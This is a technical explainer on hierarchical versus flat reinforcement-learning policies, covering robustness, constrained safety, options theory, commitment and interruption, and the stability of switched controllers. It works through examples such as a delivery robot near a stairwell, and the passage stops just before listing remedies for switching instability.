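# Hierarchical and flat policies in reinforcement learning: robustness and safety

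## Flat policies, hierarchical policies, and what robustness and safety mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. The policy is now usually a neural network. A flat policy chooses a basic action, such as a wheel speed or a set of joint torques, at every time step. In a hierarchical policy, a high-level policy picks a skill or a subgoal every so often, and a low-level policy picks the basic actions that carry it out.

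Does this split make behaviour more robust, so that performance holds up better when conditions change? And can it guarantee safety by itself, without a component that enforces it? The answers depend on what "robust" and "safe" mean, and researchers use both words loosely. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) identifies four meanings of safety in the literature: consistent performance, respect for stated constraints, an objective that matches the designer's real one, and a way for humans to intervene. Its working definition of safe learning also includes robustness. That suits a broad review but would merge the two questions here, so "safe" below means only that the system respects stated constraints.

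### A robot, a room and a stairwell

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a long overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, define it by five ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

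$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a room to a door, with an open stairwell in the middle of the floor. The state is the square the robot stands on, and the actions are moves to a neighbouring square. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The short route takes 8 moves. Three of them run along the edge of the stairwell, where the floor is slippery, and each has a one-in-nine chance of sending the robot down the stairs, which ends the crossing. A detour along the wall takes 12 moves and has no risk of a fall.

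The detour has a return of $0.9^{11}$, or 0.314. The short route would have a return of $0.9^7$, or 0.478, if the robot always arrived. It arrives with probability $(8/9)^3$, about 70%, so the expected return is 0.336, which is still higher than the detour's. The optimal policy for this problem therefore takes the short route and sends the robot down the stairs in about 30% of crossings.

The learning algorithm worked correctly here, but the reward counts a fall only as a missed delivery. An obvious repair is to subtract a penalty for falling, and in this room a penalty of just over 0.1 is enough to make the detour the better choice. But calculating that number required knowing the exact slip probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to squat without dropping too low. Their paper, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a penalty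 works about as well as their constrained method if somebody picks the right weight, but that the right weight varies a great deal between tasks and it is unclear how to pick it in advance.

### Skills that last several steps

A flat policy makes 8 or 12 separate decisions on the way to the door, where a person would more likely see only one, which way to go round. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave that idea its most widely used form, the option. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$, where $I$ is the set of states in which the option may start, $\pi$ is the policy it follows while it runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops on arriving in state $s$. One of their examples is an option for opening a door. It may start only where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops when the door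 is open. Another example is an option for docking a robot with its charger. It may start wherever the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or the charger drops out of view. A basic action is also an option, one that always lasts one step.

For the delivery robot, "follow the wall to the door" and "take the short way past the stairs" are both options. The definition allows the second because $I$ restricts where a skill begins and $\beta$ determines where it ends, but neither limits the states in between.

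Once choices last several steps, the high-level policy no longer faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because the time between its decisions varies. It faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which each choice leads to a next state and also to a duration $\tau$. The reward for choosing option $o$ in state $s$ is everything the agent collects while the option runs,

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1} R_{t+\tau}\big],$$

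and the value of the state where the option ends counts with a weight of $\gamma^\tau$. Sutton and colleagues state the link as a theorem: any Markov decision process with any fixed set of options gives a semi-Markov decision process, provided that the agent runs each option until it stops. The proviso matters. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, the result does not cover an agent that can break off an option halfway.

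A hierarchy mostly makes planning and learning easier for the robot. Sutton and colleagues planned routes through a grid of four rooms, first with single moves and then with eight ready-made skills for walking to a doorway. Correct estimates spread outward from the goal by one square per round of calculation with single moves, but by one room per round with the doorway skills, which covered the whole grid in two rounds. The doorway skills could not reach a goal in the middle of a room on their own, because each one ends at a doorway.

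The hierarchy does not make the delivery robot's choice of route any safer. With its two options, the high-level policy makes one decision, between the same values as before, 0.336 and 0.314, and it picks the short way past the stairs. The hierarchy has cut the number of decisions from eight to one without changing what the agent maximises. It has also removed the dangerous squares from the high-level view, in which a successful crossing consists only of a start by the near wall and an arrival at the door. A safety check that ran only when the high-level policy chose an option would find nothing wrong with that crossing.

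### Subgoals, and the engineer's two loops

In many hierarchical agents, the high-level policy emits a subgoal $g$ every $k$ steps, often a position or a body posture, instead of choosing from a fixed list of skills. A single low-level policy $\pi(a|s,g)$ takes the subgoal as an extra input. During training it earns reward for getting closer to the subgoal, for example $-\lVert s_{t+1} - g \rVert$, the negative of the remaining distance. Researchers call this a goal-conditioned hierarchy. In the language of options, each subgoal specifies an option that stops after $k$ steps. Klissarov and colleagues note that researchers also often let options start in any state, which removes the restriction on start states, the only part of the triple that could have held a precondition.

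The idea is older than options. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992, usually cited as 1993) described a chain of managers and sub-managers in which each level sets tasks for the one below. Under "information hiding", each level knows the state of the world only at the level of detail of its own tasks. Under "reward hiding", a sub-manager earns its reward for completing the task it was set, even if the task was a bad one, and earns nothing for disobeying to serve the larger goal. The aim was to let low levels become competent before the high levels had learned which tasks to set. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system started out slower than ordinary flat learning and then overtook it.

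Reward hiding has a drawback in the room with the stairwell. If the high-level policy places a subgoal on the far side of the opening, a low-level policy trained on distance alone will steer straight at it and still score well on its own reward. The designer has to account for the stairwell in the choice of subgoals, in the low-level reward, or in a separate mechanism.

Control engineers use a similar arrangement called layered control, in which a slow outer loop sets a reference, such as a desired speed or joint angle, and a faster inner loop drives the machine towards it. Dayan and Hinton mention work by Jameson from 1992 that falls between layered control and hierarchical reinforcement learning. In it, a high-level agent issued reference trajectories on a slow timescale, and a low-level agent learned to follow them from a signal based on the squared error. The gap between what the high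 level commands and what the low level achieves is called the tracking error. It matters for safety because a robot commanded to stay 20 centimetres from the stairs can still fall down them if its wheels can stray 30 centimetres from the commanded path.

Layered control also shows that whether a policy counts as "flat" depends on which layers are counted. The humanoid that Mestres and colleagues trained has one learned policy, which runs 50 times a second. It outputs target joint positions, and a conventional proportional-derivative controller turns these into motion by pushing each joint in proportion to its position error and the rate at which that error changes. Their drone policy likewise outputs velocity commands for an onboard controller to track. A reinforcement-learning researcher would call both policies flat, although a control engineer would see an outer loop and an inner loop.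 Very few robots run a learned policy without a hand-built controller beneath it, so a comparison between "flat" and "hierarchical" usually compares one learned layer with two, with the same hand-built controller beneath them in both cases.

There is some dispute about what makes an agent hierarchical. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm defines the hierarchy rather than the architecture, since even a single undivided network can encode options somewhere in its weights. That is a reasonable way to organise a survey of learning methods. The architectural definition is more useful for studying how a split affects a running robot, because it lets us treat the training method as a separate cause. A two-level agent may do better because it has two levels, or because its designers trained the low level on a thousand varied subgoals, and a flat policy could have benefited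 from that variety too.

### Four kinds of robustness

Robustness is always relative to a particular kind of change. A robot that recovers from a shove may fail when its camera shifts, so four cases need separate names.

- **Disturbances.** A passer-by bumps the robot, or a motor delivers a little more or less than the policy asked for. The world works as before, with something extra acting on it.
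- **Changed dynamics.** The robot carries a heavy parcel, or a wheel has worn down. The same action in the same state now has a different effect, and goes on having it.
- **Corrupted observations.** The robot stands one metre from the stairs and its sensor reads one and a half. The policy responds to the reading.
- **Unfamiliar tasks.** The door is in another wall, or there are two stairwells. Nothing is broken, but training never covered this.

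*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks for testing robustness, makes much the same distinctions. It places separate "disruptors" on the observation, the action and the environment. Within the environment, it separates changes to the robot's own body, such as a torso lengthened from 0.3 to 0.5, from outside influences such as wind. It counts altered friction as an outside influence, whereas the list above would class it as changed dynamics because it persists, so the boundaries are a matter of convention. Unfamiliar tasks belong more to the literature on transfer, and Klissarov and colleagues expect reusable skills to help with transfer.

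The best-known formal treatment covers only part of this ground. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition rule $p$ with a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible rules, and asks for the policy with the best return under the worst member of the set:

$$\max_\pi \; \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right].$$

In its usual form this addresses changed dynamics, and disturbances if the set is wide enough, but not faulty sensors. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) reports that trained agents tolerated disturbed actions fairly well and suffered more from disturbed observations and dynamics. Testing a hierarchy only with noisy actions is therefore an easier test of robustness than disturbing its observations or dynamics.

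In all four cases, robustness concerns performance, which usually means return. A policy can therefore be robust but unsafe. If the short route earns about the same return whether or not the robot carries a parcel, the policy is robust to parcels, but the robot still falls down the stairs three times in ten. A policy can also be safe but perform poorly, as when a robot never moves and so delivers nothing.

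### Three strengths of safety claim

Safety in the constraint sense starts from a safe set $C$, the states the system is allowed to be in. For the delivery robot, let $C$ be every square more than a metre from the stairwell. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank claims about a constraint in three levels, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides them in nearly the same way, into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees.

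The weakest claim in common use is about an average. Give each time step a cost $c_t$, here 1 if the robot is too close to the stairs and 0 otherwise, and require the expected total to stay under a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d.$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, the usual starting point for work on safe reinforcement learning. Brunke and colleagues place the bound on expected cost in their lowest level of safety, alongside penalties in the reward, as a way of encouraging safety. A stronger claim is that the robot stays in $C$ for the whole crossing with probability at least $1-\delta$. The strongest is that the robot is certain to stay in $C$ at every step, under the proof's assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

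The first claim differs from the others because a policy can meet a budget on average and still exceed it on many crossings. Suppose the budget is 25 steps per crossing and a trained policy averages 15, with a standard deviation of 17. The average is well under the budget, so the constraint holds. But costs cannot be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests a skewed distribution. In one distribution that fits these figures, 56% of crossings have zero cost and 44% have a cost of about 34 steps, so nearly half exceed the budget. A mean of 15 by itself guarantees only that no more than 60% of crossings reach 25 steps.

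A single step too close takes the robot out of the safe set, even if the crossing stays within budget. Two policies with the same average cost of 15 can therefore have very different probabilities of staying in the safe set. A policy that takes exactly 15 steps too close on every crossing has a probability of zero, while one that keeps clear on 99 crossings in 100 and gets stuck beside the stairs for 1,500 steps on the other has a probability of 99%.

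A small enough budget guarantees safety with high probability. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of $\delta$ expected unsafe steps per crossing guarantees a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the crossing has none. Mestres and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for discounting. Guaranteeing 99% safety this way requires a budget of 0.01, which is 2,500 times smaller than 25. Discounting the costs weakens the guarantee because late violations count for less. Over 500 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula for a nominal 99% guarantees only about 70%. A policy can also meet the safety requirement without meeting the budget. The policy that got stuck for 1,500 steps meets the 99% requirement but far exceeds the 0.01 budget, which is why Mestres and colleagues call the two formulations "not equivalent".

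Brunke and colleagues state the probability of safety for each time step, while Mestres and colleagues state it for the whole trajectory, so the two kinds of probability can't be compared directly. If the risks at each step are independent, a robot that is safe at each step with probability 99.9% has about a 61% chance of completing a 500-step crossing without a violation, which makes it less safe than a robot with a 99% chance of completing the whole crossing safely.

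A system that stays in the safe set with high probability will still leave it sometimes if it runs often enough. If each crossing is safe with 99% probability, a fleet that makes 1,000 crossings a day will leave the safe set about ten times a day. Test runs cannot guarantee safety, because a true failure rate of 3% is still plausible after 100 crossings without a violation. A safety guarantee here means a proof that the system stays in the safe set, either always or with at least a stated probability, so it has to come from assumptions and an argument.

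*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, but notes that they need accurate models and make behaviour conservative. Soft constraints need no explicit model because the agent learns about danger from experience, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* classifies most of the field's work as using them. So when an article on a hierarchical method calls its agent safe, it most likely means that the agent's average cost is low.

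### What a fair comparison needs

Few hierarchical robots rely on the hierarchy alone for safety. Many also have explicit enforcement, meaning any mechanism whose purpose is to keep the system safe. Examples include a shield that blocks dangerous actions as the robot runs, a control barrier function that computes which actions keep the robot in the safe set, a cost constraint during training, and skills verified beforehand. A flat policy can have most of these too, so an experiment that compares a plain flat policy with a shielded hierarchy changes both the policy structure and the enforcement.

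Comparing a flat policy with a shielded hierarchy does not show how much of the difference is due to the hierarchy and how much to the shield. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flat policy leaves the safe set in 20% of crossings and the shielded hierarchy in 1%. If the hierarchy without the shield fails in 19% of crossings and the flat policy with the shield in 1%, the shield accounts for nearly all of the improvement. If the unshielded hierarchy failed in only 3%, the hierarchy alone would also prevent most of the failures, but the original two figures would be the same.

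A fair test therefore has four arms: flat, flat with enforcement, hierarchy, and hierarchy with enforcement. Comparing the two arms without enforcement shows the effect of hierarchy alone, which is the subject of the second question. Comparing the two with enforcement shows whether the same mechanism works better or worse with a hierarchy. It might work worse, for instance, if a shield keeps overruling a low-level policy that is still pursuing its subgoal. All four arms need the same sensors, the same amount of training and the same variety in training conditions. Otherwise, the training setup could also explain any difference between them. To measure robustness, researchers need to test all four arms under each kind of change separately and report return and violations side by side.

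## What theory says a hierarchy changes

Theory alone can answer part of the comparison between a flat policy and a hierarchy. The definitions determine what each can represent, and a few theorems cover how quickly an agent learns with ready-made skills and what it loses by sticking to them.

### A hierarchy is a flat policy with a memory

Suppose the delivery robot stands on a square where "follow the wall" would move it left and "take the short way" would move it straight ahead. Someone who knows only the square cannot predict the next move, but someone who also knows which option is running can. A single policy with one extra item of memory, the current option, therefore reproduces the two-level robot exactly. When it arrives in state $s$ with option $o$ in memory, it updates the memory and then acts:

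$$o' = \begin{cases} o & \text{with probability } 1-\beta_o(s) \\ \text{a new draw from } \mu(\cdot|s) & \text{with probability } \beta_o(s) \end{cases} \qquad\quad a \sim \pi_{o'}(\cdot|s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the high-level policy, $\beta_o$ is the stopping rule of option $o$, and $\pi_o$ is the option's policy. Sutton and colleagues write the combined policy as $\text{flat}(\mu)$. If the high level issues a subgoal every $k$ steps, the memory must also include a countdown to the next decision.

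In a fully observed Markov decision process, a hierarchy's memory of which option it is running does not raise the best achievable return. Two runs that reach the same state can achieve the same future return, whichever option brought them there, so the same action is best for both. Some memoryless flat policy is therefore optimal, and a hierarchy can at most match it.

The same reasoning covers safety. If the agent receives a reward of −1 when it first leaves the safe set, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise, then its expected undiscounted return is minus the probability of ever leaving the safe set. With finitely many states and actions, some memoryless flat policy maximises this return too, so that policy is at least as likely to stay safe as any hierarchy.

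This argument applies only when the agent can observe the full state. A robot that cannot sense whether its gripper is full has to remember whether it was picking something up or putting it down, and the current option can store that information. A flat policy with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can store it too. An experiment with noisy sensors that compares a hierarchy with a memoryless flat policy therefore partly tests memory.

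A hierarchy can also do worse than the best flat policy, because a fixed set of options may exclude the best behaviour. In the four-room grid, Sutton and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in the middle of a room. Agents that had only the doorway skills found the goal much sooner at first than agents with single moves, but they ended up worst of all because they could reach it only by chance while moving between doorways. Adding the single moves to the options makes the best behaviour possible again. Klissarov and colleagues give an example closer to robustness, in which a fixed door-opening skill fails on a stuck door. Opening the door takes an unusual push and jiggle, which a policy free to choose every movement could have found.

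Within those limits, an agent that plans with options achieves the value it planned for if its models of those options are correct. Sutton and colleagues point out that planning methods that group states together generally lack this property, even with correct models. But a worn wheel makes the agent's models wrong, so the property no longer applies.

### Best for the part, worse for the whole

So far the options have been fixed. When an agent also learns its skills, the result can be optimal in more than one sense. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008; first published in 2000) distinguishes two of these senses. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks and gives each one a stopping rule. The programmer can also attach a pseudo-reward to the states where a subtask may end, and the agent uses this pseudo-reward only to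 learn that subtask.

A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest return of all policies that fit the hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ learns a recursively optimal policy, which may earn a lower return than a hierarchically optimal one.

Dietterich shows the difference in a maze of two rooms joined by an upper and a lower door. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room, and every move gives a reward of -1. The first subtask ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door, and the second ends at the goal. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower door.

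For example, a robot may be two moves from a room's lower door and four from its upper door. The exit subtask's reward depends only on the number of moves it takes to leave the room, so its best policy uses the lower door. But the goal is six moves from the lower door and only two from the upper, so the whole trip takes $2+6=8$ moves instead of $4+2=6$. The robot takes the longer route even though each subtask's policy is the best for its own reward.

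Giving the exit subtask pseudo-rewards of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one fixes this. The robot then compares 6 with 8 and chooses correctly. But those pseudo-rewards are the values of the doors under the best overall policy, which is what the agent was supposed to learn. Dietterich mentions an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses at these values and corrects them. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the hierarchical problem repeatedly and is not always faster than solving the flat one.

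A badly chosen stopping rule can trap the robot in an endless loop, which is worse than a detour. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer lets the second subtask end when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right room, by analogy with the first. From most squares in the right room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot walks back out. The first subtask then sends it in again, and the cycle repeats. Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make. A flat policy trained on the original reward can't fail this way because it has no subtask boundaries.

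Recursive optimality is still worth accepting because it lets an agent learn each subtask without knowing where it will be used, so the agent can reuse the same exit skill when the goal moves. However, the skill is learned without regard to what lies beyond the door. If the lower door opened onto the stairwell, the exit skill would still lead the agent through it from nearby squares. This is one way that skills can combine unsafely.

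### Learning faster, or slower

A hierarchy that cannot improve on the best flat policy may still help an agent find a good policy sooner. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, prove a result about this in terms of regret, the reward an agent misses while it is still learning. If the optimal policy earns an average of $\rho^*$ per step, the regret after $T$ steps is

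$$\Delta(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t.$$

One analysis covers an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible values for every reward, transition probability and option duration, and acts as though the most favourable combination were true. It therefore tries options that might still turn out well, and the ranges shrink as it collects data. The version for single actions is an established algorithm called UCRL.

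The comparison assumes that somebody supplies the options and that they stay fixed. Each option must end in a state where another can start. It also needs three more conditions: the options allow the same average reward as single actions, there are no more options than actions, and no option can run longer than some limit $L$. With constants and logarithms left out, the bound on regret with options, divided by the bound without them, is then at most

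$$\frac{D_{\mathcal{O}}\sqrt{S} + L}{D\sqrt{S}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{n}{T}}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, and $n$ is the number of times the agent chose an option during the $T$ steps. The diameter $D$ is the expected time the quickest policy takes to travel between the two states that are furthest apart, and $D_{\mathcal{O}}$ is the diameter for an agent that has only the options. Long options help by reducing the second factor, which is one third when the average option length is 9, but they hurt by increasing the first factor if they make some states harder to reach.

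Options help in one example, a square grid $d$ squares on a side with one rewarding target. After reaching the target, the agent reappears on a random square. Each of its four options repeats a move in one direction for a number of steps drawn uniformly from 1 to $m$. Because an option can stop after one step, the agent can still reach a neighbouring square fairly quickly, and the diameter grows by at most $m(m+1)$. On a 100-by-100 grid with $m=7$, the diameter rises from 198 to at most 254, and the ratio of the regret bound with options to the bound without them is about 0.64. With $m=40$ the ratio is roughly 2, so the bounds favour single moves. Ratios of upper bounds need not match ratios of actual regrets, but Fruit and Lazaric also measured regret in simulation and found the same pattern. As $m$ grew, options first reduced regret and then made it worse than learning without them.

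The options lose their advantage if each one must move exactly $m$ steps and cannot stop early, even though nothing else about them changes. The optimal behaviour is still available, but the agent may have to wait for a lucky restart to reach an adjacent square. The diameter becomes $D(1+m^2)$, which is 9,900 for $m=7$, and no value of $m$ meets the condition for an improvement.

If the options exclude the best policy, the regret has an extra term that grows in proportion to time. An agent whose options allow at most 0.09 reward per step, where 0.10 is possible, loses 10,000 in reward over a million steps, and more training does not reduce this loss. For the options in this analysis, the limit on option length also rules out any chance of visiting the same state twice while an option runs, which could easily happen to a robot on a slippery floor. Without the limit, the regret bound with options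 eventually becomes worse than the bound without them. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this is a real weakness of options or a limitation of their proof.

Results of this kind usually assume that good options are available from the start. *Planning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zahavy, Hasidim and colleagues, 2019) also assumes that the options are optimal. An agent collects $n$ items in a world without randomness, and for each item it already has an option that takes the shortest path there. The high level still has to choose the order, and a simple rule for that can fail badly. If one item is slightly nearer to the agent on the right and the other $n-1$ are close together on the left, an agent that always goes for the nearest item collects the single one first. By the time it reaches the rest, discounting has made them nearly worthless, so it earns about $1/n$ of the best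 possible return. Even with perfect options, no deterministic rule that uses only the current value of each option can guarantee more than $24/n$ of the best return.

An agent that isn't given options has to discover them, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that this can take more data and computation than solving the task with a flat agent. The extra training is worthwhile mainly when the agent can reuse the options on many tasks. An experiment that gives a hierarchy pretrained options and counts only later training leaves out the data and computation used to learn them.

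### What commitment costs

While an option runs, the high-level policy does not reconsider its choice, which Klissarov and colleagues call commitment. This saves computation because the agent makes one high-level decision for many steps, but the high level may respond late to a disturbance.

Suppose the delivery robot acts every 50 milliseconds and its high-level policy sets a new subgoal every $k=10$ steps, or every half second. If a passer-by bumps the robot just after a subgoal is set, that subgoal stays in force for almost half a second. If bumps are equally likely at any moment, the average wait for a new subgoal is a quarter of a second. A flat policy takes the bump into account at its next step, within 50 milliseconds.

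The low-level policy also reacts at its next step, which is often enough. If the robot is knocked a few centimetres sideways in the middle of an empty floor, the low level steers back towards the same subgoal, which is still a sensible place to go. The high level's delay matters when the disturbance makes the subgoal wrong. Suppose the bump leaves the robot 1.3 metres from the stairwell, with the opening directly between it and the subgoal. A low-level policy trained only to reduce the distance to the subgoal drives straight ahead. The safe set ends one metre from the stairs, so at one metre per second the robot leaves it after 0.3 seconds, but the high level may not choose a new subgoal for 0.5 seconds. With $k=40$, the wait could be two seconds, and the robot would reach the opening after 1.3 seconds.

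An option that ends only when its task is complete can delay the high-level policy's next decision even longer. Sutton and colleagues allow options to time out, which limits the delay.

A false sensor reading that lasts one step can corrupt the subgoal only if it coincides with a high-level decision, which happens one time in ten when $k=10$, but the bad subgoal then lasts ten steps. On average, the robot spends as much time pursuing bad subgoals as it would if it made a new decision at every step, but the errors are rarer and last longer. At one metre per second, a bad subgoal moves the robot 5 centimetres if it lasts one step and 50 centimetres if it lasts ten, so the longer error is more dangerous near a stairwell.

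Randomness gives an agent a reason to change course. In the deterministic world that Zahavy and colleagues study, an agent that has set off towards the right item never has a reason to turn back. They note that this no longer holds when movements have random outcomes, because the agent may end up somewhere that makes another item the better target. A benchmark without disturbances can therefore hide much of the performance an agent loses by committing to a choice.

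### Stopping an option early

The obvious remedy is to let the high level break off an option when something better is available. Sutton and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this never lowers the expected return. Let $Q^\mu(s,o)$ be the expected return from running option $o$ from state $s$ until it stops, and following $\mu$ afterwards. Let $V^\mu(s)$ be the expected return from choosing a new option with $\mu$ straight away. Whenever the agent is in the middle of $o$ and finds that

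$$Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s),$$

it may stop $o$ and choose again. If $\mu'$ is the policy with these interruptions, then $V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^\mu(s)$ in every state. The inequality is strict in any state from which an interruption has some chance of happening.

To see why, suppose the agent uses the interruptible version of an option once and then returns to the old policy. Runs without an interruption are unchanged. In a run with one, the reward collected before the interruption is also unchanged. From there the agent expects a return of $V^\mu(s)$ if it switches and $Q^\mu(s,o)$ if it continues, and it switches only when $V^\mu(s)$ is larger. Using the interruptible option once therefore cannot lower the expected return. The same argument applies to the second option the agent chooses, then the third, and in the limit to an agent that always allows interruptions.

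The gain can be large. In one example from Sutton, Singh and colleagues, an agent crosses an open plane using seven controllers, each of which drives it to a fixed landmark. Going from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps, while the best possible path takes 425. If the agent can interrupt a controller before reaching its landmark, it cuts the corners and needs 474 steps. Interruption thus removes 72% of the excess steps with no new skills and hardly any extra computation. Their paper *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* motivates the idea with robots whose engineers already have working controllers and need a good way to switch between them.

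The proof uses the true values of $Q^\mu$ and $V^\mu$, but a trained agent has only estimates. Suppose carrying on is really worth 0.50 and switching 0.45, but the agent estimates 0.46 and 0.49. It switches and loses 0.05. If both estimates are known to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the agent can avoid such a loss by switching only when the estimated gain exceeds $2\varepsilon$, which guarantees a positive real gain. However, $\varepsilon$ is rarely known for a neural network, particularly in states that training hardly covered, and a bump may well put the robot in one of those states.

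The values must also reflect how the robot's actions currently affect the world. They still do after a one-off bump, which changes the robot's state but not the effects of its actions. A heavy parcel changes those effects, so a robot relying on values learned without it may make the wrong switch. Some methods try to address this by training options for the worst case or with an emergency stop.

The theorem also assumes that the options are fixed. Klissarov and colleagues point out that an agent that learns its options and can interrupt them may learn to end every option after a single step, which reduces the hierarchy to a flat policy.

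The theorem's most important limitation for safety is that it covers only expected return. Suppose the delivery robot starts from a square near the wall, where the detour is the better choice, and a bump pushes it onto the original starting square. From there, the expected return is 0.314 for the detour and 0.336 for the short way past the stairs. An agent that follows the interruption rule therefore switches to the short way. This raises its expected return, as the theorem guarantees, but also raises its chance of falling down the stairs from zero to 30%.

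### Which results bear on robustness

The regret bounds concern only learning speed. They compare two learners in an environment whose rules never change, so they do not cover how a trained policy performs when, for example, a robot's wheel wears down. Learning speed can still affect the results of a robustness test. If both agents get the same short training, the faster learner may cope better with disturbances only because it has learned more, and longer training might close the gap.

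The theory of commitment and interruption shows no advantage in robustness to disturbances for a hierarchy over a flat policy that reconsiders everything at each step. A hierarchy that can interrupt its options recovers some of the performance it loses by committing to them. None of these theorems shows that either design handles changed dynamics better. The strongest theoretical case for a hierarchy is in unfamiliar tasks, where an agent can keep a skill it learned without reference to any one goal, provided the skill still suits the new task.

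In all of these cases, a flat policy with the same memory as the hierarchy can behave identically. If the hierarchy proves more robust in an experiment, training did not find that flat policy. The difference must come from how the two agents learned or from what their designers built into the skills.

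## When safe skills combine safely and when they do not

Making every skill in a hierarchy safe does not guarantee that the high-level policy can combine them safely. A skill is safe only from certain starting states, and the previous skill determines where it starts. Safe skills do combine safely under extra conditions, and researchers have proved versions of this result for learned policies.

### A car that reaches the bend too fast

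Suppose a car has two skills. "Drive fast" holds 30 metres per second, which is safe on a straight road. "Turn" brakes on the approach to a bend and then steers round it, which is safe if the car enters the bend at 10 metres per second or less. The brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, so the distance it needs is

$$\frac{30^2 - 10^2}{2 \times 5} = 80 \text{ metres}.$$

If the high-level policy switches to "turn" 50 metres before the bend, the car enters it at $\sqrt{30^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 50} = 20$ metres per second. The grip a bend requires grows with the square of the speed, so the tyres need four times as much grip as at 10 metres per second, and the car may leave the road.

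Both skills would pass their own tests, "drive fast" on straight roads and "turn" from a slow entry. When the switch happens, the car is within every limit because its speed is safe for a straight road, but it can no longer slow down in time for the bend. A check therefore has to consider speed and distance together. With $d$ metres left before the bend, the car can still slow down enough if its speed $v$ satisfies $v^2 \le 100 + 10d$. At 50 metres, the maximum is about 24.5 metres per second.

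### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

The car fails because of one late switch. Repeated switching can also cause a failure when each switch looks harmless. Let $x$ and $y$ be two errors that a controller should bring to zero, and consider two controllers:

$$\text{A:}\quad x' = -0.1x + y, \quad y' = -10x - 0.1y$$

$$\text{B:}\quad x' = -0.1x + 10y, \quad y' = -x - 0.1y$$

The prime means the rate of change per second. Under either controller alone, the state circles the origin clockwise on a shrinking ellipse. Each turn takes about two seconds and shrinks the ellipse by 18%, so both errors approach zero.

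Controller A's ellipse is tall and narrow, and controller B's is short and wide. When A takes the state from the x-axis to the y-axis, the state moves from the narrow part of A's ellipse to the tall part, and its distance from the origin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\,e^{-0.05}$, or about 3. A would bring the state back in during the next quarter turn. But if the high level switches to B at the y-axis, the state starts at the narrow part of B's ellipse, and its distance grows by the same factor on the way to the x-axis. Switching at every axis crossing in this order multiplies the distance by about 82 in a full turn.

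Suppose the safe set is every state within 10 of the origin, and the system starts at a distance of 1 on the x-axis. The distance never exceeds about 3 with either controller alone, but with the switching it reaches 3 and then 9, and the system leaves the safe set just over a second after the start.

If the order is reversed, so that B runs from the x-axis to the y-axis and A runs back, the distance shrinks to about 0.3 of its previous value every quarter turn, much faster than with either controller alone. The same two skills can therefore make a system very stable or highly unstable, depending on when the high level switches. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, point out that careful switching can stabilise a system even when all its controllers are unstable on their own.

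*Stability of Planar Switched Systems* gives a simple test for two-dimensional linear systems that circle the origin under the worst possible switching. The test compares the system's distance from the origin before and after one turn under that switching. If the distance has shrunk, the system is stable under any switching, and if it has grown, some switching pattern makes it grow without limit.

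Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, gives a more widely applicable condition based on Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like measures that do not rise while a given controller runs. Switching is stable if each controller's Lyapunov function is lower every time the controller restarts than when it last stopped. One such function for A is $10x^2 + y^2$. In the example, this function is about 9 when A stops on the y-axis, at a distance of 3 from the origin, and about 820 when A restarts on the x-axis, at a distance of 9, so it does not meet the condition.

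There are three main ways to prevent this kind of instability:

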